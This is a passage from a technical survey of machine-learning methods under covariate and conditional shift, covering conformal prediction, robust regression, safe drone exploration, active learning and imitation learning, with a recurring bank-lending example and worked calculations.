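The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration samples. With 100 equally weighted examples, the true coverage of a 90% interval typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one sample to another. With an effective sample size of 25, it varies by about 6 points. In the wing-noise experiment, the smaller effective sample size fully explained why coverage varied more with weighting. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies the coverage that a bank can expect from the one sample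 it has.

Errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, proved that under covariate shift the loss is at most

½ E_src[ |ŵ(x) − w(x)| ]

where ŵ is the estimated weight, rescaled to average 1 over the source. Suppose the bank estimates a weight of 10 instead of 20 for low-income people and gets everyone else's right. It is then in effect preparing for a population with 11% low-income applicants, while the real share is 20%. The difference is 8.9 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 81%. Actual coverage falls that far only if the intervals do very badly for low-income applicants.

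If the kind of shift is unknown, the designer can instead fix the weights in advance, for example by giving recent examples more weight. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much coverage this approach can lose, but the bound is generally above zero. Weighting by the true density ratio loses no coverage under covariate shift.

### Using every example for training and calibration

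Split conformal prediction can't use the calibration examples for training, which is a problem when labels are scarce. In *JAWS*, Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) avoid the split by adding importance weights to the jackknife+, an earlier method.

For each of n training examples, the method trains a model without that example and measures the model's error on it. Each model then predicts the output for the new input. Subtracting each model's error from its prediction gives n lower values, and adding it gives n upper values. The interval runs from a low weighted quantile of the lower values to a high weighted quantile of the upper values.

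The theorem guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, so an interval designed for 90% coverage is guaranteed only 80%. Coverage was higher in experiments by Prinster and colleagues, who used 200 training examples from each of five UCI datasets and shifted the test inputs. Average coverage was above 90% on every dataset with both neural networks and random forests. Weighted split conformal prediction had similar coverage and interval widths, but its coverage varied more between samples. The main experiments used the true weights, and estimated weights gave similar results.

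Training 200 models often takes too much computation, so the paper also includes a faster version that estimates how the model's parameters would change if each example were removed. This version's coverage guarantee holds only in the limit, as the sample size or the accuracy of the approximation grows.

The same calculation can also start from an interval and find its coverage. In radiotherapy, a dose within about 10% of the best one may count as safe, and a doctor needs to know how likely the predicted dose is to fall in that range. The method finds the largest prediction interval that fits inside the safe range and reports its coverage. If that interval corresponds to α = 0.05, the prediction is safe with a guaranteed probability of at least 90%. This probability is again an average, so it doesn't apply to a particular patient.

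### Covering every distribution in a ball

Weighting needs the target inputs and assumes that P(y|x) stays the same. The method in *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) needs neither the target inputs nor this assumption. The researchers cite Michael Jordan's argument that pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially when unrecorded factors affect the label. The method's prediction sets cover the true answer with the chosen probability for every distribution in a divergence ball around the source, including those where P(y|x) differs.

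The method needs only the distribution of the model's errors, which is one-dimensional however many inputs there are. A shift of a given size in inputs and labels can't shift the errors by more than that size. If an interval misses a fraction e of source cases, an adversary with a Pearson ball of radius ρ can raise this to at most e + √(ρe(1 − e)), the same formula as for the worst-case error rate earlier. The designer sets this to 10%, solves for e and uses the corresponding percentile of the calibration errors:

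| Radius ρ | Percentile of source errors | Width relative to ρ = 0, if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 92.6 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 96.1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 99.2 | 1.60 |
| 3.65 | 99.7 | 1.83 |

The last row uses the smallest radius that includes the bank's current applicants. Its intervals are less than twice as wide as the ordinary ones, but errors with heavier tails would make them wider. Estimating such a high percentile also takes more data. With the exact finite-sample correction, the bank needs at least 383 calibration loans to get a finite interval.

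If the shift is larger than the chosen radius, coverage falls gradually. An interval built for ρ = 0.1 still covers at least 77% of cases when the real shift has size 1, while the coverage of an ordinary 90% interval could fall to 60%.

Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius by looking for regions of the calibration data where the model does badly. They draw random directions in the input space and, along each one, find the slice with the lowest coverage among slices containing at least a set share of the examples, such as a third. They then widen the intervals until the worst slice reaches the desired coverage in most directions, and calculate the corresponding radius. A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which errors grow most. They call the approach heuristic, and it assumes that future data will differ from the calibration data no more than parts of the calibration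 data differ from the whole.

They tested the sets on newly collected versions of three image datasets, where the shift arose naturally. On the new CIFAR-10 images, ordinary conformal sets designed for 95% coverage contained the true label 88% of the time. On the new ImageNet images, sets designed for 90% coverage contained it 80% of the time. The robust sets had higher coverage on all three datasets, with each method of choosing the radius, and were not substantially larger.

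They also shifted the inputs of nine UCI datasets artificially, with a coverage target of 95% and a fixed radius of 0.01. On five of them, ordinary sets fell short of the target, while the robust sets' average coverage exceeded it. The theorem didn't guarantee this result, because the measured shifts on these five were all larger than 0.01, and one was 3.65. These shifts were evidently less harmful than the worst possible shifts of the same size. Results on the other four datasets were mixed, and the radius was too small for some of them.

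### Treating the two kinds of shift separately

A bank can see from its applicants' files how the inputs have changed, so guarding against every possible input change ignores information it already has. Ai and Ren reweight the calibration errors for the observed input shift and use a worst-case percentile only for changes in P(y|x). Their method reduces to that of Tibshirani and colleagues when P(y|x) does not change, and to that of Cauchois and colleagues when the input distribution does not change.

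Treating the input shift and the conditional shift separately can make a large difference. Suppose the bank measures shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and allows a conditional shift of 0.01. The worst-case calculation then uses the 93.7th percentile of the weighted errors instead of the 90th. A single ball would also have to include the input shift of 0.43 from the earlier table, for a total radius of 0.44. The bank would then need the 99.95th percentile and about 2,100 calibration loans to get a finite interval. With separate treatment, about 300 loans are enough, even for low-income applicants.

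Ai and Ren compared the methods in a simulation with 50 inputs and 2,000 examples each from source and target, where P(y|x) differed between the two by a known divergence of 0.01. Both ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell short of the 90% coverage target. The single-ball method covered more than 90% and often gave infinite intervals. Their method had almost exactly 90% coverage when given the correct radius, and coverage stayed close to 90% for radii from 0.005 to 0.025.

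They then ran three tests based on real data, with a target of 80%:

| Task | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Predict outcomes of a programme on attitudes to learning (simulated outcomes) | Students who took part | Students who did not |
| Predict whether income exceeds $50,000 | New York | South Dakota |
| Predict willingness to share COVID headlines | Original study, 811 people | Replication, 1,583 people |

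In all three, ordinary and weighted sets had coverage below 80%. The single ball gave much larger sets than necessary, while the separate treatment came close to 80% coverage over a wide range of radii with much smaller sets.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-ball method, because Ai and Ren set the ball's radius by adding the estimated input shift to the conditional shift. Cauchois and colleagues would have chosen the radius from the calibration errors, which might have made it much smaller. But a smaller radius wouldn't have included the full shift, so the guarantee would no longer have applied.

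The conditional radius remains a matter of judgement, since unlabelled target inputs contain no information about it. Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a few labelled target examples, or showing the user how the sets grow as the radius increases. The bank could obtain labelled examples by lending to a small random group of low-income applicants. When the weights are hard to estimate, a doubly robust version of the method also models the distribution of the errors at each input.

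### Guarding against inputs that move

Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025), in *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build their prediction sets with a Wasserstein ball, so the guarantee can extend to inputs unlike any past example. They also require the miss rate to be below 10% in at least 95% of calibration samples, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average.

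Without shift, a standard way to get this guarantee is to add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality. With 250 calibration examples, the margin is 7.7 percentage points, so the interval may miss only 2.3% of them. The Wasserstein method instead calculates the highest miss rate an adversary could cause by moving the examples a limited distance, called the radius. The radius has to cover both the sampling error and the shift.

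In their test with five inputs, the shift had a size of 0.61 and they put the sampling error at 0.89, totaling about 1.5. As expected, radii of 0.5 and 1.0 were too small after the shift, while 2.0 met the coverage target. The Hoeffding intervals also met it because they were very wide, although their guarantee doesn't apply under shift.

The sampling term of 0.89 came from a rule of thumb. The radius the theorem requires depends on constants that nobody can compute, and it shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs and labels combined. When d is 10, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. A practical benefit of the theorem is that the bank can train the model and build its intervals on the same data.

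Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data*, widen predictions as inputs get farther from the training data. Their method returns a probability box, which gives lower and upper limits on the cumulative distribution of the answer. It uses a calibration set to measure how the model's errors grow with distance, fits a curve that encloses those errors, and extends the curve to more distant inputs.

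They tested it on eight UCI datasets, holding out the inputs farthest from the centre. The table gives results on these inputs for four of the datasets. The first comparison method is a single network that predicts a mean and a variance, and the second is a Bayesian average of networks. Breadth is the average gap between the box's limits, divided by the width of the range that contains the middle 90% of answers.

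| Dataset | Coverage, single network | Coverage, averaged networks | Coverage, probability box | Breadth of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 46% | 89% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Boston housing | 15% | 94% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Concrete | 62% | 99% | 100% | 13 |
| Naval propulsion | 50% | 100% | 100% | 242 |

On all eight datasets, the boxes covered every answer for inputs far from the training data, but they were too wide to be useful. A breadth of 1 equals the range of the middle 90% of all answers, regardless of input, and every box was wider than that on average. On the naval data, the breadth was 235 even for inputs close to the training data. Coverage far from the training data also depends on the fitted curve still enclosing the errors there, which closer calibration examples can't confirm.

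### When the model's decisions cause the shift

If the bank uses its predictions to decide who gets a loan, its next borrowers depend on its past data. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift. The standard weighted theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem assumes that the target distribution is independent of the calibration sample. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), a successor to JAWS, extends the weighting to this case, including when the bank makes several rounds of decisions.

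That result gives valid sets for a lending policy that the bank has already fixed. If the bank uses the sets to choose the policy, the guarantee fails, because the bank then tends to pick policies whose risk the data happen to understate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) addresses how to choose the policy. The bank starts with its current policy, which it knows to be safe, and a new one that it expects to be more profitable. It caps how much more likely the new policy can make any decision than the current one does. The cap starts low, and the bank raises it as long as the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, stays within its tolerance.

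Each weight is the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a decision. The bank knows these probabilities exactly because it wrote both policies, so it avoids the difficulty of estimating a density ratio. It must still assume that applicants and their repayment behaviour stay the same. If the old policy never approved a certain kind of applicant, the capped policy won't either, so the bank can increase approvals only among the kinds of applicants it has approved before.

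Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In the molecule design tests, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that couldn't be made. The guarantee holds for the average loss, so a single deployment can still exceed the limit. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims to keep the risk within the limit with high probability, and to estimate the weights more efficiently.

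## Predicting quantities and choosing safe actions

When the robust classifier has no evidence, it gives every label the same probability. A model that predicts a quantity, such as the profit on a loan, can't do this because no probability distribution is uniform over an unlimited range. The regression version of the method therefore needs a base distribution P₀(y|x) to fall back on, which was optional for the classifier. This distribution describes what the designer would predict without any data.

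### Robust regression

*Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) uses the same relative loss as the classifier with a chosen fallback: the predictor's log loss minus that of the base distribution. The adversary chooses a distribution of outcomes at every input, but has to match the source averages of y² and of y·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, give the derivation. The solution again has the density ratio in the exponent:

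P̂(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) exp(−r(x) [θ_y y² + 2y θ_x·φ(x)])

If P₀ is a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the whole exponent is quadratic in y, so the prediction is normal too. Collecting the terms in y² and y gives its variance and mean:

σ²(x) = 1 / (2 r(x) θ_y + 1/σ₀²)

μ(x) = σ²(x) [μ₀/σ₀² − 2 r(x) θ_x·φ(x)]

The predicted mean is a weighted average of the base mean μ₀ and the value that the source pattern implies, −θ_x·φ(x)/θ_y. The weights are 1/σ₀² for the base mean and 2 r(x) θ_y for the source value, so the prediction moves towards the base mean as source examples become rarer.

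Suppose the bank measures profit in thousands of dollars and chooses a base distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training gives θ_y = 12, and the source pattern implies a profit of 2 for some applicant.

| Density ratio r(x) | Variance | Standard deviation | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

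For a low-income applicant, whose density ratio is 0.05, the bank would predict a profit of about $1,090 with a standard deviation of $670.

The variance can never exceed σ₀², so if the designer chooses too narrow a base, the model will be overconfident where it has no data. The variance also depends on x only through r(x), so the model can't represent profits that vary more for one kind of borrower than for another with the same density ratio. At r = 10, the predicted standard deviation is $60 even if profits on such loans vary by hundreds of dollars. The classifier is similarly overconfident at large ratios.

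As with the classifier, training uses only source outcomes and doesn't require importance weights. The gradient for θ_y is the source average of μ² + σ² − y², and the gradient for θ_x is the average of (μ − y)φ(x). A designer can also use the last hidden layer of a neural network as φ(x) and train the whole network this way.

Guo and colleagues bound the error when the source covers only part of the target. Let m be the share of target inputs that the source covers, C a cap on the importance weights, and H a cap on the base distribution's mean squared error on the target. Leaving out the sampling terms, the target error is at most

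m · C · (average predicted variance on the source) + (1 − m) · H

With m = 0.8, C = 5, an average variance of 0.04 and H = 1, the bound is 0.36. As coverage shrinks, the bound approaches the error of the base, whereas ordinary regression can be arbitrarily wrong on the uncovered part. But H is an assumption about target outcomes that the bank can't check with source data.

### Estimating what a new policy would earn

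Guo and colleagues use the method to estimate how well a decision policy would do before anyone tries it. For the bank, the input is now an applicant and a decision, such as the size of the loan, and the outcome is the profit. The source data are records from the old policy. The shift arises because the new policy makes different decisions, and the mix of applicants may also change.

They turned nine UCI classification datasets into problems of this kind, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class and 0 otherwise. When only the policy changed, estimators built on robust regression were the most accurate in over 90% of 360 conditions. With a change in the inputs as well, there were 1,260 conditions, and the table counts how often each family of estimators was best:

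| Family | Density ratio known | Density ratio estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary regression | 148 | 265 |
| Robust regression, ratio set to 1 | 93 | 84 |
| Robust regression, ratio for the policy only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression, full ratio | 607 | 161 |

The full correction won most often when the ratios were known. When Guo and colleagues had to estimate the ratios, it won only 161 times, and the version that ignored the change in inputs did much better. The part of the ratio that describes the inputs was harder to estimate, and errors in it apparently did more harm than leaving it out.

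### Each new trajectory is a new target

Unlike a bank, which can't choose who applies, a robot's controller can choose where the robot goes next. In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) use this choice to collect data safely. Their main example is a drone that has to learn to land quickly. Near the ground, the air under the rotors changes the lift in ways that are hard to model, so the drone has to learn these effects by flying there. It may crash if it tries a fast landing too early.

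The known physics covers most of the motion, and the model learns only the remaining force d:

mass × acceleration = thrust − weight + d(height, velocity)

The flights so far are the source, and the next planned trajectory is the target. The laws of physics don't change between flights, so covariate shift is a much safer assumption here than for loans. The controller can also keep the importance weights small by planning trajectories close to ones it has already flown.

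Liu, Shi and colleagues give two bounds on the error in d. The first covers the average squared error over the target:

E_trg[(y − f̂(x))²] ≤ W · [1/(2RB + 1/σ₀²) + λ + 4M·𝓡 + 3M² √(log(2/δ)/2n)]

Here f̂ is the predicted mean, W is a cap on the importance weights, R is the smallest estimated density ratio at any training example, and B is a lower limit on θ_y. λ is the margin the adversary gets on each statistic, M is the largest difference between any two functions the model could learn, and 𝓡 measures how easily the model can fit random noise. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, but it is loose in practice. With M = 1, W = 5, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.64, 16 times the variance of 0.04 that the model predicted at r = 1 in the example above.

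An average is also of limited use for safety, because one large error can crash the drone. The second bound covers the largest error, on the assumption that every target state lies within a distance ε of the training data. The true force must change by at most L per unit of distance and the model's prediction by at most L̂, which makes both functions Lipschitz:

largest error ≤ 1/√(2RB + 1/σ₀²) + √λ + (L + L̂) ε

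If the first term is 0.2, λ is zero, both constants are 1 and ε is 0.3, the error is at most 0.8. The designer can limit L̂ by constraining the network's weights, but has to assume a value for L.

The proofs are weak where they replace the squared error (y − f̂)² with |y² − f̂²|, which can be smaller. If the true force is 1 and the prediction is −1, the squared error is 4 and its replacement is 0. The second proof also assumes that a condition holds for every training example, although training satisfies it only on average. The bounds are therefore more useful for showing what makes exploration risky, such as large weights and long distances from the data, than for certifying that a flight is safe.

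A further theorem turns an error in the force into an error in the flight path. If the force error never exceeds ε_m, the gap between the actual and planned states shrinks exponentially until it is at most γ·ε_m. For motion in one dimension,

γ = (1/K) √(1/Λ² + 4)

where K and Λ are the controller's gains, which set how strongly it corrects deviations. With K = 10 and Λ = 1, γ is 0.22, so a force error of 0.8 leads to a combined error in position and velocity of up to 0.18. Surrounding the planned trajectory with a tube of this radius shows where the drone could end up.

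### How the algorithm selects a trajectory

The algorithm starts with a pool of candidate trajectories and repeats these steps:

1. Predict the unknown force and its standard deviation σ(x) along each candidate.
2. Set ε_m to β times the largest σ(x) on that candidate.
3. Draw the tube, and reject the candidate if any part of the tube is unsafe.
4. Fly the remaining candidate with the lowest cost, for example the fastest landing.
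5. Add the new measurements to the training data and retrain the model.

In step 2, Liu, Shi and colleagues use a multiple of the largest predicted standard deviation instead of either error bound, because they consider the bounds hard to evaluate. They justify this by assuming the true force is a random draw from the normal distribution the model predicts. This gives up the worst-case protection, because the check is now only as reliable as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

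Even if that estimate is right, they chose small multiples, setting β to 0.5 for the pendulum described below and 1 for the drone. A normal variable falls within half a standard deviation of its mean 38% of the time and within one standard deviation 68% of the time. β would have to be about 2 for 95% confidence at a single state, and possibly larger for a whole trajectory.

The base distribution also limits how much error the algorithm can estimate for an unfamiliar trajectory. In the pendulum test, the base distribution's variance was 0.5, so ε_m could never exceed about 0.35, however far the candidate lay from the data. If the real force error could be larger than that, the algorithm might approve an unsafe trajectory. The algorithm also checks σ(x) only on the planned path, while the tracking theorem requires a limit on the error everywhere the system might go.

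### The pendulum and the landing drone

Both tests were simulations. In the first, an inverted pendulum had to follow a swinging motion in an unknown wind without its angle exceeding 1.5. The algorithm chose among swings of different sizes, starting with small ones and moving to larger ones as it learned. The tracking error fell over successive rounds.

In the second test, a drone descended from a height of 1.5 and had to touch down at a speed below 1. The simulator modeled ground effect with a neural network trained on real flight data. The algorithm again started cautiously and chose faster landings as data accumulated, staying within the safety limit. Liu, Shi and colleagues compared it with Gaussian processes, the usual tool for safe exploration. With a Gaussian process, the designer picks a kernel that determines how quickly uncertainty grows away from the data. Robust regression achieved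 shorter landing times than Gaussian processes with either of the two kernels they tried.

They attribute the difference to how hard it is to choose a good kernel for the ground effect, particularly when the model has to predict forces in three dimensions. That is plausible, but a simulator built from a neural network may also give an advantage to a method that can use a neural network to learn. The selection loop can work without a certified error bound, at least in two simulated tasks with a limited set of trajectories.

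Later work also restricts actions according to the model's uncertainty. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) adds an uncertainty-aware safety constraint to the controller. In 100 simulated runs per task, the safest of three algorithms stayed safe in every run with a pole balanced on a cart and in 98 runs with a drone. The other two had at most 19 safe runs with the pole and none with the drone.

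*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) addresses a case the loop above does not cover, where the model is too uncertain to certify any action as safe. Its controller takes exploratory actions until the uncertainty is low enough to certify one. In one simulated run this took about six seconds, and the system stayed within the safe region throughout.

### Asking for the labels that could prove the model wrong

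A bank that makes a few trial loans to learn about low-income applicants is exploring too. Choosing which labels to collect is called active learning. The most common strategy, uncertainty sampling, is to label the example whose prediction has the highest entropy. It works badly if the model is confident and wrong. If an ordinary model predicts a 5% default rate for low-income applicants, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the bank would first make trial loans to applicants whose predicted rate is closer to 50%. The robust prediction of 47% has an entropy of almost 1 bit, so the bank would start with the low-income applicants.

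Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart illustrate the problem with a synthetic example. Logistic regression could fit the full dataset fairly well, but an active learner using it started with one label from each class, the second of which was noisy. It inferred a boundary between the two points and kept selecting points whose labels would locate this boundary more precisely. After ten labels it was still extending the false pattern to the rest of the data, because it was already confident in the regions where labels would have refuted the pattern and so did not sample there.

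Active learning satisfies the covariate shift assumption because the learner selects examples by their inputs, without seeing the labels. The labelled examples are the source and the whole pool is the target. The robust classifier's entropy is an upper bound on its expected loss, so collecting labels that reduce the entropy lowers the bound, although the loss itself may not fall at every step.

Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart tested the idea on four small UCI datasets with two classes each. They followed the first 20 labels over 30 random splits of the data, and compared active learners with passive ones, which received labels at random:

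| Dataset | Ordinary and reweighted active learners | Robust active learner |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | Higher log loss than ordinary passive learning throughout | Better than or comparable to every passive method |
| Seed | Higher log loss than ordinary passive learning throughout | Better than or comparable to every passive method |
| Banknote | Higher log loss for the first 10 labels | Better than or comparable to every passive method |
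| E. coli | No such early penalty | Better than or comparable to every passive method |

The robust active learner's log loss was below 1 bit, the loss of a uniform guess, from the start. It also had the lowest error rate for almost every number of labels. On E. coli, the ordinary model's extrapolations were mostly correct, and with 20 random labels it overtook the robust model trained on random labels.

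A simpler strategy, asking for the label of the input most under-represented in the source, did not clearly beat random selection with the same robust model, presumably because some under-represented inputs are easy to classify. On two of the four datasets, Banknote and E. coli, the density ratios were so small or so large that Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart had to set the adversary's margins differently.

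### Learning from an expert seen in the wrong places

A robot can avoid some exploration by copying an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action from the current state. But the robot's small mistakes take it into states that the expert never visited, where it makes larger mistakes. A second kind of covariate shift arises when the recordings misrepresent which states the expert visits, for example because a sensor often breaks down in summer.

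Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, address the second kind with an adversary over inputs. Their method, DrilDICE, solves

minimise over policies the maximum over d of E_d[disagreement with the expert] − α · D(d, recorded states)

where d is a distribution over states and D is an f-divergence that keeps it close to the recordings. With no other limit and α = 0, the adversary would put all its weight on the single state where the robot does worst. DrilDICE therefore also requires d to satisfy the Bellman flow condition. The frequency of each state must match how often episodes start there plus how often other states lead to it, with later steps discounted. The expert's true distribution satisfies this condition, so adding it doesn't exclude the case that matters.

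The condition is very restrictive. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the recordings contain only the expert's actions, the expert's distribution is the only one that satisfies the condition exactly. The adversary can then select only that distribution, and the method amounts to finding the correct importance weights. In practice the adversary can select other distributions too, because the algorithm has to approximate the condition from limited samples.

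Results from a small grid world with four rooms fit this explanation. Seo and colleagues increased one room's share of the recordings from 8.9% to 40%. On a scale where the expert scores 100, ordinary cloning scored 88.5 and DrilDICE scored 95.0. In the worst quarter of episodes, cloning scored 55 and DrilDICE scored 80. A version that looked for the most favourable distribution instead of the worst one scored 94.2, close to DrilDICE's 95.0.

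On simulated walking robots, the choice made a large difference. These are some of the average scores over five repetitions:

| Robot and recordings | Ordinary cloning | Worst case, no flow condition | Most favourable case, with flow condition | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, typical and unusual states in equal shares | 35.4 | 36.7 | 8.6 | 67.1 |
| Walker, typical and unusual states in equal shares | 22.9 | 45.1 | 8.1 | 73.7 |
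| Cheetah, typical and unusual states in equal shares | 38.0 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Cheetah, mostly early steps | 72.7 | 61.8 | 24.4 | 77.1 |
| Cheetah, mostly late steps | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

DrilDICE had the highest average in 17 of 18 tests with rebalanced states or actions, and in 11 of 12 where the recordings over-represented certain times. Every method, including DrilDICE, failed when there were few recordings of how the expert starts a run (last row). Seo and colleagues did not consider noisy experts or changes in the robot's environment, and they left real-world tests to future work.

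### When the environment changes too

If the robot moves to a different environment, the expert may still respond to each state in the same way, but the robot will encounter different states. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, place a Wasserstein ball around each state on the expert's trajectory and train the robot to match the expert under the worst distribution in the ball. The recordings contain no actions for these neighbouring states, so the method estimates those actions from the expert's action and its derivatives at the recorded state. A separate adaptive controller is meant to keep the real system inside the ball. They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to avoid unsafe regions.

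*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) lets the robot stop instead. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses recordings of the expert's states and actions in the old environment, and of the states alone in the new one. It picks one policy and a small set of alternatives, all of which agree with every recorded action. The robot follows the first policy until any alternative would act differently, and then stops. Like the adversary over labels, the alternatives represent what could still be true given the data.

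A few validators are enough. Suppose the expert's policy and 20 validators are independent draws from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the expert's policy disagrees before any validator does is at most 1 in 21. A minimax argument extends this bound to every policy that fits the recordings, if the algorithm chooses the validators at random from a suitable distribution. Goel and colleagues prove that the robot will rarely stop in the old environment and will do nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. For policies without randomness, the required number of recordings doesn't grow with the length of the task unless the possible total penalty does.

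This guarantee covers only the costs before the robot stops. That suits the paper's example of a car that can pull over, but a drone in mid-air needs a safe way to stop.

### Tests on physical robots

In recent tests on physical robots, researchers have mostly tried to prepare the model for unfamiliar states by changing its training data. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), policies learned from simulated demonstrations flew a small Crazyflie drone around real obstacles. With ordinary behavior cloning, the drone sometimes kept moving backwards when its sensors showed a clear path ahead. With the policy trained on more risky states, it recovered and completed the task.

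In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied a stair-climbing robot that predicts its next positions and its uncertainty about them. The predicted uncertainty was well calibrated on the training data but too low on test data. They generated laser scans from slightly shifted viewpoints, paired them with paths leading back to the expert's route, and then recalibrated the uncertainty on held-out examples. In real-world tests, the robot completed more runs than with the baseline methods, and its prediction sets contained the correct positions more often. The recalibration assumes that errors on new staircases will be about as large as those on the held-out examples, so it doesn't protect against a much larger shift.

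*ARCADE* (2025) updates a model of a drone's motion during flight. On recordings of real flights, it predicted the motion more accurately than the other methods for every load tested. A heavier load changes how the drone responds in a given state, which makes this a conditional shift. The drone can adapt because it keeps measuring the results of its actions, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake.

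## Where the guarantees fail

Because repayment records arrive slowly, a bank can keep lending long after P(y|x) has changed. Suppose 2% of hotel workers used to default, and a collapse in tourism raises this to 40%. The mix of applicants hasn't changed, so r(x) is 1 everywhere. The robust bias-aware classifier then reduces to logistic regression and still predicts a 2% chance of default for hotel workers. This prediction has an entropy of 0.14 bits but a log loss of 2.3 bits, about 16 times as much.

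The guarantee fails here because the adversary could only choose labellings that matched the old default rate, and the true labelling does not. The bank could not detect this from the new applications. The density ratio is exact, the source covers the target, and the effective sample size equals the number of loans.

### Finding out what caused the loss

A bank with a few hundred repayment records from new borrowers could test its model on them, even if it had too few to train a new one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this situation that splits the model's extra loss on the target into parts due to covariate shift and conditional shift.

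P(y|x) can only be compared at inputs that occur in both populations. They therefore define a shared input distribution S(x), proportional to P_src(x)P_trg(x)/(P_src(x) + P_trg(x)), which favours inputs that are common in both. Let R_src(x) and R_trg(x) be the model's expected loss at x under the source's and the target's P(y|x). The extra loss is the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_src] − E_src[R_src], which is large if the target has more of the hard cases that the source also contains
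- E_S[R_trg] − E_S[R_src], which is large if P(y|x) has changed for the worse at shared inputs
- E_trg[R_trg] − E_S[R_trg], which is large if the model does badly on inputs that the source rarely or never contains

A domain classifier supplies the weights for these averages. With the same number of source and target examples, the weight of a source example is the classifier's probability that it came from the target. This probability can't exceed 1, so the averages are usually much more stable than importance-weighted ones.

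Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, predicting whether people had a job. They built a different shift into each test, so they knew what the method should find:

| Training data and target | Main cause identified | Remedy | Target accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out | Conditional shift | Add education to the inputs | 61%, 70% |
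| Only people up to 25, to everyone | Inputs missing from the source | Collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | Covariate shift, more of it from familiar hard cases | Reweight the training data | 69%, 80% |

Reweighting was enough in the last test because the training data included some people of every age.

The division between the terms is partly arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, because one covariate term uses the old P(y|x) and the other uses the new one. Suppose the bank's model misclassifies 20% of low-income past borrowers but 40% of low-income applicants, and 5% of everyone else in both groups. If low-income people make up 1% of borrowers and 20% of applicants, the overall error rises from 5.15% to 12%. The method attributes only 0.4 points of this rise to conditional shift, because low-income people make up just 2% of the shared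 distribution. But the overall error would have been 8% if their error rate had stayed at 20%, so the change in P(y|x) added 4 points. The method can therefore miss a conditional shift among people who were rare in the source.

### How common conditional shift is

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to five tabular datasets of US census and traffic records. Among 169 pairs of source and target where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of cases. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) They also trained 22 kinds of model, with 200 settings each, on selected pairs:

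| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
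| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift themselves because, among the natural shifts they studied, covariate shift was prominent only in the one over time. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy on the source predicts its accuracy on the target. When mainly the inputs shifted, the models that did best on the source also tended to do best on the target. The relationship was much weaker under conditional shift, so a bank that picks the model with the best record on past borrowers may not get the best one for its applicants.

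The likely cause is missing variables. In the Puerto Rico example, adding English-speaking ability as an input cut the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Recording more inputs can restore the covariate shift assumption, but it also reduces overlap, as described earlier.

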